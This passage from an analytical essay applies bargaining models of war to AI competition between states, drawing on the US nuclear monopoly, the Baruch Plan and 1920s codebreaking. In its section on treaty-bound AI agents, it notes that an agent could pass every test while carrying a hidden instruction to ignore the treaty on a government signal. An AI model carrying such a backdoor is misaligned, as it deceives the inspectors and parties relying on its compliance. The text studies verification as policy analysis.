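A temporary lead can make agreement harder because each side has to trust the other to keep the bargain after the balance of power changes. A leader about to lose its advantage may prefer to use it while it lasts, and a follower that expects to fall further behind may prefer to act early. This commitment problem can stop two states from agreeing even when neither has any secrets. The evidence is mostly theoretical, supported by historical cases of war and arms control, so applying it to AI means arguing by analogy.

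### A lead that will shrink

Suppose a leader and a follower have 100 units to divide in each of two periods. If they fight now, the winner takes all 200. The leader would win with probability 0.8, and each side would lose 10 units by fighting. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150 to the leader and 0.2 × 200 − 10 = 30 to the follower. Since fighting wastes 20 units, both would prefer some divisions of the 200 to fighting.

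Suppose the follower is catching up, and by the second period the leader's chance of winning will have fallen to 0.3. The follower makes the final offer in that period. Fighting over the remaining 100 would be worth only 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20 to the leader, so the follower offers 20 and the leader accepts. In the first period, the follower can give up at most 100. Peace is therefore worth at most 120 to the leader, so the leader chooses to fight, which is worth 150.

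The follower would promise to give up 50 in the second period to avoid this, because it would keep the other 50 and it expects only 30 from conflict. But both sides know that once the second period arrives, the follower will have no reason to give up more than 20.

If the leader's chance will fall only to 0.7, the follower will have to offer 60 in the second period. Peace can then be worth up to 160 to the leader, so a deal exists. In general, if the chance falls to *q*, peace is worth up to 100 + (100*q* − 10), which reaches 150 when *q* is 0.6. If *q* is lower than 0.6, bargaining fails.

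A leader that loses only its advantage in negotiating skill has no such reason to fight. The example already gives the follower the best possible bargaining position in the second period. If the leader's chance of winning stayed at 0.8, it would still get 70 in that period, and peace could be worth 170. The reason to fight arises only when the follower is also catching up in power.

Fearon stresses that the declining state in this situation fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, rather than a later attack. Some Americans made a similar case for preventive war in the 1940s, before the Soviet Union had a nuclear bomb. Better forecasting doesn't help, since both sides already agree about who would win. It could even do harm if a complacent leading state learned from it exactly when its lead would end.

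Fearon's main historical example is 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian power. Russia might have liked to promise not to press Austria too hard in the Balkans. But once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to accept a more aggressive policy, so the promise would not have been credible. Fearon also blames the war on misjudgements about who was willing to fight, so the shift in power is only part of his explanation.

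### How large a shift is too large?

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derived a general condition. Bargaining breaks down when the rising side's outside option grows by more than the surplus. In the example, the follower's outside option grows by 30, from 30 to 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60, while the surplus is only 20.

By Powell's condition, the leader's chance could fall to 0.4 before a deal became impossible. The example has a stricter threshold of 0.6 because the follower makes the final offer and can keep the whole surplus in the second period. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the result depends on who will have the stronger bargaining position later. The leader could strengthen its position by committing now to fight if it is later offered less than 50, perhaps through an AI delegate with locked instructions. Below 0.4, this would not work because the follower would rather fight than offer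 50.

How big a shift it takes to cause war also depends on how much damage the war would do. In Fearon's version, which goes on indefinitely, fighting does one-off damage, and a very small shift can be enough. Suppose each period counts for 95% as much as the one before it, and war would harm the declining state as much as losing everything in dispute for two periods. If its rival's chance of winning is 0.2 now, a rise to just under 0.22 makes war worthwhile. Powell instead assumes that war permanently destroys part of what the states are fighting over. If it destroys a tenth, the shift has to be larger than about 0.11, even for very patient states. If it destroys half, no shift is large enough. On this reasoning, a closing AI lead is much more likely to provoke sabotage or a trade cut-off than a nuclear war, unless the less destructive conflict escalates.

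### A lead that will grow

An AI lead might also widen, for example if the leader's systems speed up its own research. In that case, the leader is the one that cannot make a believable promise.

Suppose the leader would win a conflict with probability 0.6 today and 0.9 in the second period. The first period contains 100 units and the second, which is four times as long, contains 400. Fighting now is worth 0.4 × 500 − 10 = 190 to the follower. If the follower waits, it can get at most 100 in the first period. In the second, the leader makes the final offer and has to leave the follower only 0.1 × 400 − 10 = 30. Peace is worth at most 130 to the follower, so it fights now even though it will probably lose. To prevent this, the leader would have to promise the follower at least 90 in the second period and then keep that promise.

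If the second period were only as long as the first, fighting now would be worth 70 to the follower and peace could be worth 100, so the follower would have no reason to fight. Its incentive to obstruct depends on how much of the future it expects to spend under the leader's terms. A leader that wants to be left alone may therefore gain by convincing others that its lead won't last, although estimates of how long an AI lead would last are too uncertain to settle whether that is true. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) and claims that commitment problems contribute to a significant risk of war before any state develops it.

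### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states could prevent such a lead by threatening to sabotage it. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival approaching superintelligence could secretly spoil its training runs, openly attack its computers or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. If every state expects this, none will try to gain such a lead. To keep the standoff stable, they also proposed that states announce in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and make them more transparent.

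In the example, the threat works if it keeps the leader's chance of winning at 0.6. The follower could then expect at least 0.4 × 400 − 10 = 150 in the second period, so it would no longer need to fight in the first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that mutual deterrence would have the further benefit of slowing both sides down, whereas a race speeds them up.

Most objections concern what each side can observe or know. A follower has to notice the leader's progress in time, and the leader has to know what would trigger an attack. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's essay *Refining MAIM* argues that the red lines for AI development are unclear and that states could not monitor them, and it questions whether the threats would be credible. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal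 acknowledges. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* adds that the victim may struggle to identify the attacker and that the attack may not do enough damage.

Better defences could make deterrence more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* points out that if projects become very hard to hack or secretly sabotage, deterrence will depend entirely on threats of missile strikes.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage, so threats of sabotage are likely in any case. That may well be right, but it doesn't answer the objections about stability. A follower in the example has reason to obstruct early whether or not anyone has agreed on red lines, and unclear red lines make the follower more likely to attack a project that posed no threat.

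Sabotage may also work best as a surprise, and in Fearon's model an advantage to striking first narrows the bargaining range. In the earlier example with one prize of 100, state A would win with probability 0.6, and the range ran from 50 to 70. If striking first improves either side's chance of winning by 0.05, A needs at least 55 to hold back and B will concede no more than 65. If the improvement is 0.1, the range shrinks to a single point, and if it is any larger, no division removes both sides' temptation to strike. Fearon thinks such extreme cases are rare, and he found no leaders reasoning this way even in July 1914. He suggests that first-strike advantages mostly narrow the range and so make other disputes harder to settle.

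### When only the leader can check

If states could verify limits on AI, they would depend less on sabotage. But a leader might have the only good verification tool. The leader could then check the follower's compliance without being able to prove its own.

Suppose the two states with the bargaining range of 50 to 70 are considering an agreement that gives A 60 and B 40. A has an AI auditor that would catch B cheating, so A is satisfied. B has no such tool, and if A cheats, B will be left with 10. If B thinks there is an even chance of this, the agreement is worth 25 to it on average, less than the 30 it expects from fighting, so it refuses. A could raise its offer, but B would accept no less than 50. If A was honest, it would then get only 50, the same as it expects from fighting. An auditor that B trusted would remove the problem.

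A monopoly on verification therefore hurts the leader whenever others need to trust the leader's promises. It does less harm if the leader wants to dictate terms, because the leader can inspect the follower and promise little in return. A leader with this monopoly might find a hegemonic outcome easier to reach than a cooperative one, even if it would have been willing to share the gains.

### Inspections that reveal too much

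The leader could invite the follower to inspect it, but inspections can expose secrets unrelated to the agreement. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons. In the paper's model, one state might arm in secret and the other might monitor it. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather attack.

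Suppose A again gets 60 and B gets 40, and A inspects B. B gets 60 if it cheats undetected and 30 if inspectors catch it, which happens with probability *t*. Cheating is therefore worth 60 − 30*t* on average, so B complies when *t* is at least two-thirds. But the inspectors also learn about B's defences, which makes fighting more attractive to A. Without inspections, fighting is worth 50 to A. If inspections add 10*t* to that, A keeps the agreement at any *t*. If they add 25*t*, A prefers to attack once *t* is above 0.4. In that case, inspections thorough enough to show that B is complying are too dangerous for B to accept, and no other division of the 100 units solves the problem.

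Coe and Vaynman find that, without this trade-off, a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat, because the states could make monitoring as thorough as necessary. They get the same main results in an extension where both sides can arm.

Their historical cases fit the argument quite well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They made no such agreement on aircraft or armies, because civilian factories and conscripts could quickly be turned to military use, and only inspections could have verified the limits. Britain refused inspections partly because they would have revealed how poorly stocked its forces were.

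Iraq is a starker example. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. The sites it protected most closely included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the security service that guarded him, which was also responsible for hiding the weapons programmes. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. American officials nevertheless took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq had weapons to hide. Coe and Vaynman argue that thorough enough inspections could have proved it had none, since investigators established this after the 2003 invasion. But the government had already fallen by then, so the investigators' success does not show how much inspection a surviving government could have safely allowed.

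The treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles shows that better-designed inspections can ease the problem. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it could not accept them itself. The final treaty allowed inspectors into far fewer places. At one missile factory, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the technical details of the others. An AI auditor that reported only whether a state was complying would protect secrets in the same way.

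AI probably resembles aircraft more than battleships in this respect, since the same data centre can serve hospitals or weapons designers. Inspection is also risky because someone who can examine a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, may be able to copy the model. The leader could then lose its advantage, a larger loss than revealing a few weak points. Chatham House, the British policy institute, judges that China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential weights and training processes. It also sees no reason for the United States to constrain its AI industry by treaty when it can regulate the industry at home. These judgments describe current politics, though, and a sensor-like tool that never exposed the weights might change what governments would accept.

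### Slowing the change

If a rapid shift in power prevents agreement, slowing the shift might help. Fearon points out that a rising state can benefit from giving away or limiting some of its new strength, because this removes its rival's reason to attack. European powers that gained territory once did something similar by letting others make compensating gains.

Suppose the 200 units from the first example arrive in four instalments of 50, and the leader's chance of winning falls in stages from 0.8 to 0.3. The follower makes every offer. The table shows what fighting is worth to the leader at each stage and the most the follower can credibly offer for peace.

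| Stage | Leader's chance of winning | Worth of fighting | Most that peace can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 150 | 152.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 102.5 | 105 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 55 | 55 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 5 | 50 |

The leader ends up just as weak as in the case where bargaining failed, but it never has reason to fight, partly because it keeps most of its advantage until the last stage. This requires the follower to hold back its own progress for a while and the leader to be able to see that it is doing so.

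Concessions can themselves shift power, as when a state gives up territory that its rival can use to threaten it. Powell describes a 1996 model by Fearon in which two states avoid war even then, provided that each small concession changes the balance only slightly. Each new demand still leaves the state giving ground no better off than fighting would. If a concession would shift the balance sharply, as handing over a mountain pass might, patient states will fight over it. An AI leader that gave its rival access in stages would need to know which stage would cause such a shift. It might be the one that let the rival automate its own AI research, and the two sides could easily disagree about which stage that was.

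### Outside guarantees

Fearon attributes the commitment problem to the lack of a third party that can enforce agreements between states. In the example with the shrinking lead, the follower has to promise to pay 50 in the second period, when it would rather pay 20. A guarantor could make that promise believable by imposing a penalty of more than 30 for breaking it. When the lead is growing, the guarantor has to punish the leader by more than 60, because the leader would gain 60 by paying 30 instead of 90.

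It is hard to see who could impose that penalty on a state that is far ahead. Chatham House notes that most international institutions lack the power to constrain states or companies working on AI, and that regulators mostly lack the computing resources to test the strongest models independently. A group of states might impose it by threatening to withhold something the leader needs, such as chips or chipmaking machines, but its members would have to stay united.

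A third party that only monitors has an easier job. In principle, it could avoid the trade-off between transparency and security by reporting whether each side was complying and revealing nothing else. In practice, Coe and Vaynman say, a state may suspect the monitor of bias or fear that its rival's spies will infiltrate it, as reportedly happened in Iraq.

### AI agents bound by a treaty

A leader might instead build the promise into its own AI agents, which would refuse any instruction that breached the treaty, such as an order to plan an attack or train a forbidden model. A leader whose power depended on these agents could not exploit its growing advantage without their help, so it would not need an outside enforcer. The idea is speculative, but the bargaining model gives a rough idea of how reliable the agents would need to be.

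In the example with the growing lead, the leader can promise the follower up to 110 units in the second period. If it had to promise more, it would rather fight now. If the agents disobeyed the treaty, the follower would get 30. The follower will choose peace only if it expects at least 90 on average, so even with a promise of 110, it must be at least 75% confident that the agents will obey. Smaller promises require more confidence, and a promise of 90 requires certainty.

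The follower would have trouble reaching even 75%. An agent could pass every test and still contain a hidden instruction to ignore the treaty when its government gives a signal. The leader could also retrain the agents, replace them with a different model or have people do the forbidden work. The treaty's terms might also be so vague that an agent could follow its government's interpretation and still do something the follower considers a breach.

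Somebody therefore has to check the agents, and every option has a drawback. The follower's own tools are weaker by definition and might miss a flaw that the leader had hidden well. The follower has no reason to trust an auditor that the leader built. An independent inspector would need access to the agents' weights, which governments are reluctant to allow because the weights could be copied.

The two sides could make the task easier by building or examining the agent together before either has a large lead. An inspector would then have to confirm that the leader was still running the same agent, which might be possible without examining anything else in the data centre. The inspector would also have to rule out a second data centre running a different agent.

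## What did the United States gain from its nuclear monopoly?

No state has yet bound its AI agents to a treaty, but the United States once held a decisive technology alone while negotiating with a rival that was racing to catch up. It was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949. During those four years, American leaders tried to use the monopoly to win concessions and also offered to end it under international control. Neither approach got them much from the Soviet Union. The clearest concession came from Britain, an ally. This is evidence by analogy, since the bomb gave the United States a lead in power rather than in negotiating skill.

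### A small arsenal

The United States had very few nuclear weapons during its monopoly. The table shows two counts of the stockpile, one from the US Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* and one from Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*. Gartner's count is higher throughout.

| Year | Department of Energy | Gartner |
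|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

Hardly anyone knew these figures at the time. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) describes a 1949 speech in which Senator Brien McMahon complained that only a few officials could say whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. The secrecy probably helped the United States in negotiations, since a rival that knew how few bombs existed in 1946 would have had less to fear.

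The United States also sent most of its soldiers home, shrinking the army from more than eight million men to fewer than two million in nine months, according to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*. Congress was demanding the cuts anyway, but the bomb made a smaller army less risky, which may have been one of the monopoly's larger benefits.

### Atomic diplomacy

In 1965, the historian Gar Alperovitz argued that American leaders already had the Soviet Union in mind when they bombed Japan. In his account, President Harry Truman wanted to show Moscow that he had an unprecedented weapon and was willing to use it. This would weaken the Soviet claim to a share in occupying Japan and discourage Soviet expansion in Europe and Asia.

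*American Foreign Relations* considers this thesis overstated and says historians now agree that Truman was mainly thinking about ending the war. But it accepts that impressing Moscow was one motive, and that Truman expected a great advantage from the monopoly. The historian Barton Bernstein similarly argued that the government would have used the bomb anyway and saw the diplomatic benefits as a bonus.

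Even if Alperovitz was right about what American leaders intended, the bomb may not have had the effect they wanted. Three confrontations with the Soviet Union give a better idea of whether it did.

### London, September 1945

Five weeks after Hiroshima, the foreign ministers of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China met in London to prepare peace treaties with Germany's former allies. The American secretary of state, James Byrnes, thought the bomb would make the Soviets easier to deal with. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, wrote in his diary that Byrnes wanted "the implied threat of the bomb in his pocket" during the conference, according to the Department of Energy's history of the period.

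The United States and Britain refused to discuss treaties with Romania and Bulgaria until their pro-Soviet governments became more representative. The Soviet Union wanted those governments recognised as they were. It also wanted a say in controlling Japan and a trusteeship over Tripolitania, part of the Italian colony of Libya. After three weeks, neither side had obtained any of this, and the conference ended without even a joint statement. At a reception, Byrnes had told the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that he would pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket if Molotov didn't stop stalling. Molotov responded with jokes about the bomb.

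*The Allies are Pressing on you to Break your Will…* (Pechatnov, 1999) publishes the cables that Stalin and Molotov exchanged during the conference. Stalin ordered Molotov to concede nothing on Romania and not to fear a breakdown. He reasoned that if the Western powers signed a separate treaty with Italy, the Soviet Union could do the same with its satellites. In terms of the bargaining model, he had a good outside option because Soviet troops already occupied Romania and Bulgaria, and he had little reason to think that the United States would start an atomic war to remove them.

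Pechatnov thinks Stalin also took an especially tough line to reduce the bomb's diplomatic value. The cables are mostly about the Balkans, Japan and a quarrel over whether France and China could take part, so his view is partly an inference. If it is correct, the monopoly made agreement harder, because any Soviet concession would have looked like proof that the threat worked. Molotov seems to have been more willing to bargain. He suggested a deal if the Americans gave way on either the Balkans or Japan.

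Byrnes came home disillusioned with the bomb as a diplomatic weapon. In December, he met Molotov again in Moscow and settled for token changes to the Romanian and Bulgarian governments.

### Iran and Berlin

Iran looks at first like a better example of successful pressure. Soviet troops had occupied northern Iran during the war and were supposed to leave by 2 March 1946, but they stayed. The Soviet government wanted an oil concession and was supporting a separatist government in Iranian Azerbaijan. The United States demanded that the troops leave and backed Iran's complaint to the United Nations Security Council, and the troops left in May.

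Truman later claimed that he had sent Stalin an ultimatum to withdraw Soviet troops from Iran, but historians have found no record of one. Diplomacy is a simpler explanation for the withdrawal. Iran's prime minister, Ahmad Qavam, promised the Soviet Union a joint oil company if the Iranian parliament approved it. The parliament rejected it in 1947, long after the troops had left. Stalin also told the separatists' leader that keeping troops in Iran made it harder for him to object to British and American troops in other countries. The bomb may have made him more cautious, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

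In June 1948, the Soviet Union blocked the land routes to the western sectors of Berlin. It wanted the Western powers to give up their new German currency and plans for a West German state, or lose their position in the city. The United States and its allies demanded that the routes reopen, and supplied Berlin by air in the meantime. The Soviet Union lifted the blockade in May 1949 in return for little more than another meeting of foreign ministers.

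During the Berlin blockade, the United States sent three squadrons of B-29s, the type of bomber that had attacked Hiroshima, to England. American Foreign Relations says these aircraft may have been modified to carry atomic bombs, although later research indicates that they had not been. The airlift explains the outcome better than the bombers do, because it allowed the Western powers to wait out the blockade.

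The monopoly didn't prevent the blockade, but it may have limited it. Soviet forces never shot down the supply planes, and fear of an atomic war is one plausible reason. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that nuclear superiority gives a bargaining advantage mainly to a state that is resisting another state's demands and has weak conventional forces. The United States was in that position in Berlin, but not in London, where it was making demands about Romania and Bulgaria.

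### Stimson's offer

On 11 September 1945, the day the London conference opened, Stimson proposed to Truman a different use of the monopoly. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (Stimson, 1945), he recommended approaching Moscow directly, after talking to the British. The three countries would stop developing and making atomic bombs, and the United States would lock up the ones it had. Nobody would use a bomb in war unless all three governments agreed. They would also share the peaceful benefits of atomic energy. France, China and the United Nations could join later.

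Stimson expected the Soviet Union to get the bomb within four to twenty years whatever the United States did. He thought the date mattered much less than whether the Soviets were willing partners by then. He admitted that his plan was a gamble on their good faith and might help them get the bomb a little sooner. But he thought it more dangerous to keep negotiating "having this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip", because that would deepen their distrust and make them work harder on their own bomb.

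He had also considered demanding more political freedom in Russia as a condition of sharing. He decided against it because he thought the Soviets would resent the demand so much that reform would become less likely. The memorandum's main weakness is that it did not explain how anyone would check that the Soviets had stopped work.

The cabinet discussed the plan on 21 September, Stimson's last day in office, and mostly argued about whether to give away the secret of the bomb. His successor, Patterson, pointed out in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* that Stimson had not proposed telling anyone how to make the weapon. James Forrestal, the navy secretary, objected that the bomb belonged to the American people. In polls that month, about 70% of the public and over 90% of the congressmen questioned opposed sharing atomic secrets. Truman had told Stimson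 he agreed with him, but by October he was telling reporters that the engineering details would stay secret.

Truman and Byrnes preferred a plan by Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime science. Under this plan, all countries would first open their laboratories to foreign scientists, then exchange practical information under an inspection system, and finally limit themselves to peaceful uses. Bush wanted to negotiate this through the United Nations, which Stimson had warned against. Byrnes liked the idea partly because it put off direct talks with Moscow, but he asked what the United States would do with its bombs in the meantime. Bush and General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, suggested that the country keep producing bomb material for now. At a suitable point in the talks, Truman could announce that the country would make no more bombs, and inspectors could later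 check that the stored material stayed out of weapons.

At the Moscow meeting in December, the Americans, British and Soviets agreed to set up a United Nations commission on atomic energy. Byrnes accepted a Soviet request that it report to the Security Council, where each of the five great powers has a veto.

### The Baruch Plan

The American proposal to the new commission grew out of the Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946, written by a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, a public power administrator. According to *The Manhattan Project*, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer did the most to shape the report. It proposed an international authority to control the dangerous parts of the atomic industry, starting with uranium.

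Allowing only the authority to run plants would have made verification much easier, because finding any other plant would have been enough to prove a violation. When governments can lawfully run their own plants, inspectors have to work out what each one is for.

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the proposal. *The Baruch Plan* (1946), his speech to the commission on 14 June, kept the authority but added swift punishment for violators, which no country could veto. Baruch argued that there would be no time for debate. A country starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb, but one that seized an authority plant on its territory could do it in twelve months or less.

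The veto rule went back on what Byrnes had accepted in Moscow and let other powers punish the Soviet Union without its consent. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported delegates privately called the rule unrealistic. Baruch also said the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its stockpile and hand over its knowledge only after the controls were working and the punishments were in place.

Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which all countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months. His proposal included no inspections, and Truman refused to "throw away our gun" without a guarantee that others could not arm.

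The Soviet position then shifted somewhat. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* reports that scientific adviser Dmitrii Skobeltsyn warned in October that his country seemed to oppose verification altogether. In November, Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, but within the Security Council system.

On 30 December 1946, the commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. *Australian Delegation United Nations to Department of External Affairs* (1946), a cable, lists Gromyko's main objections, which were that the report left the control system outside the Security Council, rewrote the United Nations Charter's rules on the veto, and failed to make a ban on atomic weapons the first step. The plan never took effect because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security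 Council.

### Who had to go first

Under either proposal, one side had to give up its protection before it knew whether the other would do the same. Suppose a completed plan is worth 60 units to each country, a continuing arms race is worth 40, and a country that gives up its protection while the other keeps its weapons gets 10.

In Baruch's order, the Soviet Union goes first. If it thinks the United States will finish the plan with probability *p*, signing is worth 60*p* + 10(1 − *p*), which is at least 40 only if *p* is 0.6 or more. In Gromyko's order, the United States goes first and needs the same confidence in the Soviet Union. Both countries might prefer the completed plan to an arms race and still reject each other's version of it.

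Small alternating steps would require less trust. If each step exposed a country to a loss of 3 units instead of 30, it would need only about a 13% chance that the other would continue. But some of the most important steps were hard to divide or reverse. The Soviet Union could not hide its uranium deposits and plants again after showing them to inspectors, and the United States could not take back the knowledge of how to make a bomb after sharing it.

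Baruch proposed to proceed by stages. The authority's charter would either set these stages or provide a way to decide them, so whoever judged that a stage was complete would have great influence over when the United States disarmed. In later debates preserved by the National Library of New Zealand, the Soviet side complained that the authority would be an American-dominated international trust, because the United States could always count on a majority of votes. By the definitions used here, the plan was mixed. The leader offered to give up its weapon, which would have given the follower a large share of the gains, but the follower would have had little control over the timetable.

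The order of steps may not have been the only obstacle. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given it up, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his weapons either. If so, neither side's confidence in the other could have reached 60%, and Stimson's plan would probably have failed too. But trying it would have required less of both sides, because the Soviet Union would not have had to open its territory or surrender its veto, and the United States would have kept its bombs in storage on its own soil.

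### Cutting off Britain

Britain had helped to develop the bomb. In 1943, Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed that neither country would use it without the other's consent, and in 1944 they agreed to collaborate on military and commercial uses of atomic energy. Both agreements were secret. But the Atomic Energy Act, written mainly by McMahon and signed by Truman on 1 August 1946, stopped the United States from sharing atomic information with any other country, including Britain.

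The British government decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb, and tested one in 1952. Before that test, the Americans needed more than half of the uranium ore from the Belgian Congo, which they had been dividing equally with Britain, and they wanted to end Britain's say over the use of the bomb. Britain agreed to both in December 1947, in exchange for a promise of technical help with peaceful uses of atomic energy.

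The monopoly's clearest bargaining success was with Britain. The United States had something Britain wanted and could trade a little of it for concessions, without having to threaten anyone with a bomb. Britain also depended heavily on American economic aid at the time, so the monopoly was probably not its only reason for agreeing.

### The case for preventive war

Some people thought the United States should use its lead before it disappeared, a temptation described by Fearon's model of shifting power. Groves argued in a memorandum soon after the war that a ruthlessly realistic country would destroy any unfriendly power's ability to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control. A year after the Soviet test, the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said publicly that the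 United States should be willing to start a war to secure peace. The government disowned his speech, and the air force suspended a general who had talked about bombing Soviet atomic sites.

One reason for refusing to wage preventive war was moral. Truman said in September 1950 that such a war was a weapon of dictators, not of democracies. There were also strong practical reasons. In May 1949, a military committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would reduce the country's industrial capacity by 30% to 40% but would not by itself make it surrender. The Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe.

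Timing also limited what the United States gained from its monopoly. In 1946, when the Soviet Union was furthest from having a bomb, the United States had only about ten. By the time it had well over a hundred, the Soviet Union was ready to test its own. A lead in a new technology may be least useful when it is longest, because the leader has not yet had time to build much with it.

### Counting nuclear threats

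Three confrontations are too few to show how well nuclear weapons work in bargaining, so political scientists have looked for patterns over longer periods. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) covers more than 200 cases from 1918 to 2001 in which a state used a military threat to demand a change in the status quo. Threats from nuclear-armed states were no more likely to succeed than threats from other states.

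The Arms Control Association's *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, a review of Sechser and Fuhrmann's later book, counts 210 threats in total and says that nuclear-armed states succeeded just 10 times. The total includes many threats from states without nuclear weapons, including all those made before 1945, so 10 in 210 is not the success rate of nuclear-armed states. Sechser and Fuhrmann attribute the poor record to nuclear weapons being of little use for seizing territory and to the harm a state would do to its own interests by using them as punishment. They leave open the possibility that the weapons deter attacks.

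*Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig, 2013), however, examined 52 pairings of nuclear-armed opponents in crises and found that the state with the larger arsenal was more likely to win. A later chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, estimates that this state was more than ten times as likely to achieve its basic goals. In Kroenig's theory, both sides raise the risk of nuclear war until one gives in, and superiority makes a state willing to run more risk.

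The two findings don't directly contradict each other. One is about whether explicit demands succeed, which is closer to the question of whether a leader can dictate terms, and it fits what happened in London. The other is about who prevails when both sides have nuclear weapons, so it can't be used to test the effects of the monopoly the United States held until August 1949, when it had no nuclear-armed opponent.

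Both studies can count only the confrontations that took place. *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority* argues that a state with a much smaller arsenal will usually give way before a crisis starts, unless giving way would threaten its existence, so the crises that do occur involve unusually determined opponents. It finds that superiority is associated with victory when arsenals are similar in size but gives no advantage when they are very unequal. Downes and Glaser, in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, criticize both sides in the debate on related grounds. They argue that when states can avoid a crisis, those that enter it are well matched, so nobody can predict the winner beforehand.

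Stalin may likewise have avoided some confrontations because of the American bomb. These would be gains from the monopoly, but statistics on crises would miss them. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter* doubts that such statistics can settle the question, because each crisis depended on particular people and accidents. It adds that the leaders who made nuclear decisions did not feel that superiority gave them leverage.

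### How far a bomb resembles a coordination tool

The bomb could help in a negotiation only if the other side believed the United States might use it, which was hard to believe in a dispute over the Romanian cabinet. An AI delegate doesn't need a threat to win a better price or a larger fishing quota, so it could help in many disputes far too small for a war. The bomb's poor record in London is therefore weak evidence about AI negotiators, and the experiments with AI agents are a better guide.

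Sharing some coordination tools is also less of a sacrifice than giving up bombs, because a government that gives its rival a copy of an AI auditor still has the auditor. Who goes first matters much less when both can have the tool at once.

The international atomic authority Baruch proposed was the closest thing in the 1940s to a shared verification tool. He wanted it to lead the world in atomic knowledge, even in research on explosives, because otherwise it might not recognise misuse. An international AI auditor with weaker systems than the leader's could also miss misuse.

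The comparison with the bomb is closest when the tool is part of a general model that also has military uses. A leader might then ask its rival to accept inspections now in return for access to the model later, and the rival could reasonably object, as Gromyko did, that it was being asked to go first. Stimson's idea of locking up the weapons would also be harder to apply, because inspectors can count bombs in a vault, but the owner of a locked-up model may have kept a copy elsewhere.

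## What did states gain from secretly reading the other side's position?

Codebreaking gives a state an advantage in information rather than power, so it is a closer precedent than the nuclear monopoly for a forecasting tool that only one side has. A government that reads its rival's telegrams may learn the worst terms the rival would accept, while the rival still thinks those terms are secret. Historians can study what governments did with this knowledge, but applying their findings to AI is an argument by analogy. Each case raises the questions of whether the informed side got a better deal than it would have otherwise, whether the deal lasted, and what happened once the secret came out.

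### The Washington Naval Conference

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were in an expensive race to build battleships. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, invited the other powers to Washington. He opened the conference in November 1921 by proposing that they stop building and scrap many of the ships they had. This would leave the American, British and Japanese battle fleets in the ratio 10:10:6.

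The Japanese delegation, led by navy minister Baron Kato, wanted 10:10:7. Under the limits in the final treaty, the difference between that and 10:10:6 was 52,500 tons, or one and a half of the largest battleships allowed. Ferris (2015), in *Issues in British and American Signals Intelligence, 1919-1932*, says naval officers on both sides thought this gap might decide whether Japan could hold off the American fleet in a war.

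Hughes was reading Japan's telegrams. Herbert Yardley's codebreaking bureau in New York, later known as the American Black Chamber, worked for the State and War Departments and had broken Japan's diplomatic codes by early 1920. Hughes's opening surprise came before Japan had settled its position on the ratio, so its delegation had to work one out with Tokyo by telegram, which gave the bureau plenty to read.

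Markle (1985), in *Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference*, describes the most revealing message, which Tokyo sent on 28 November. It told the delegation to avoid a clash with the Americans and British, and listed four positions in order of preference:

1. a ratio of 10 to 7;
2. a ratio of 10 to 6.5;
3. a ratio of 10 to 6, if Japan could keep its new battleship *Mutsu* and the powers reduced or froze their Pacific fortifications;
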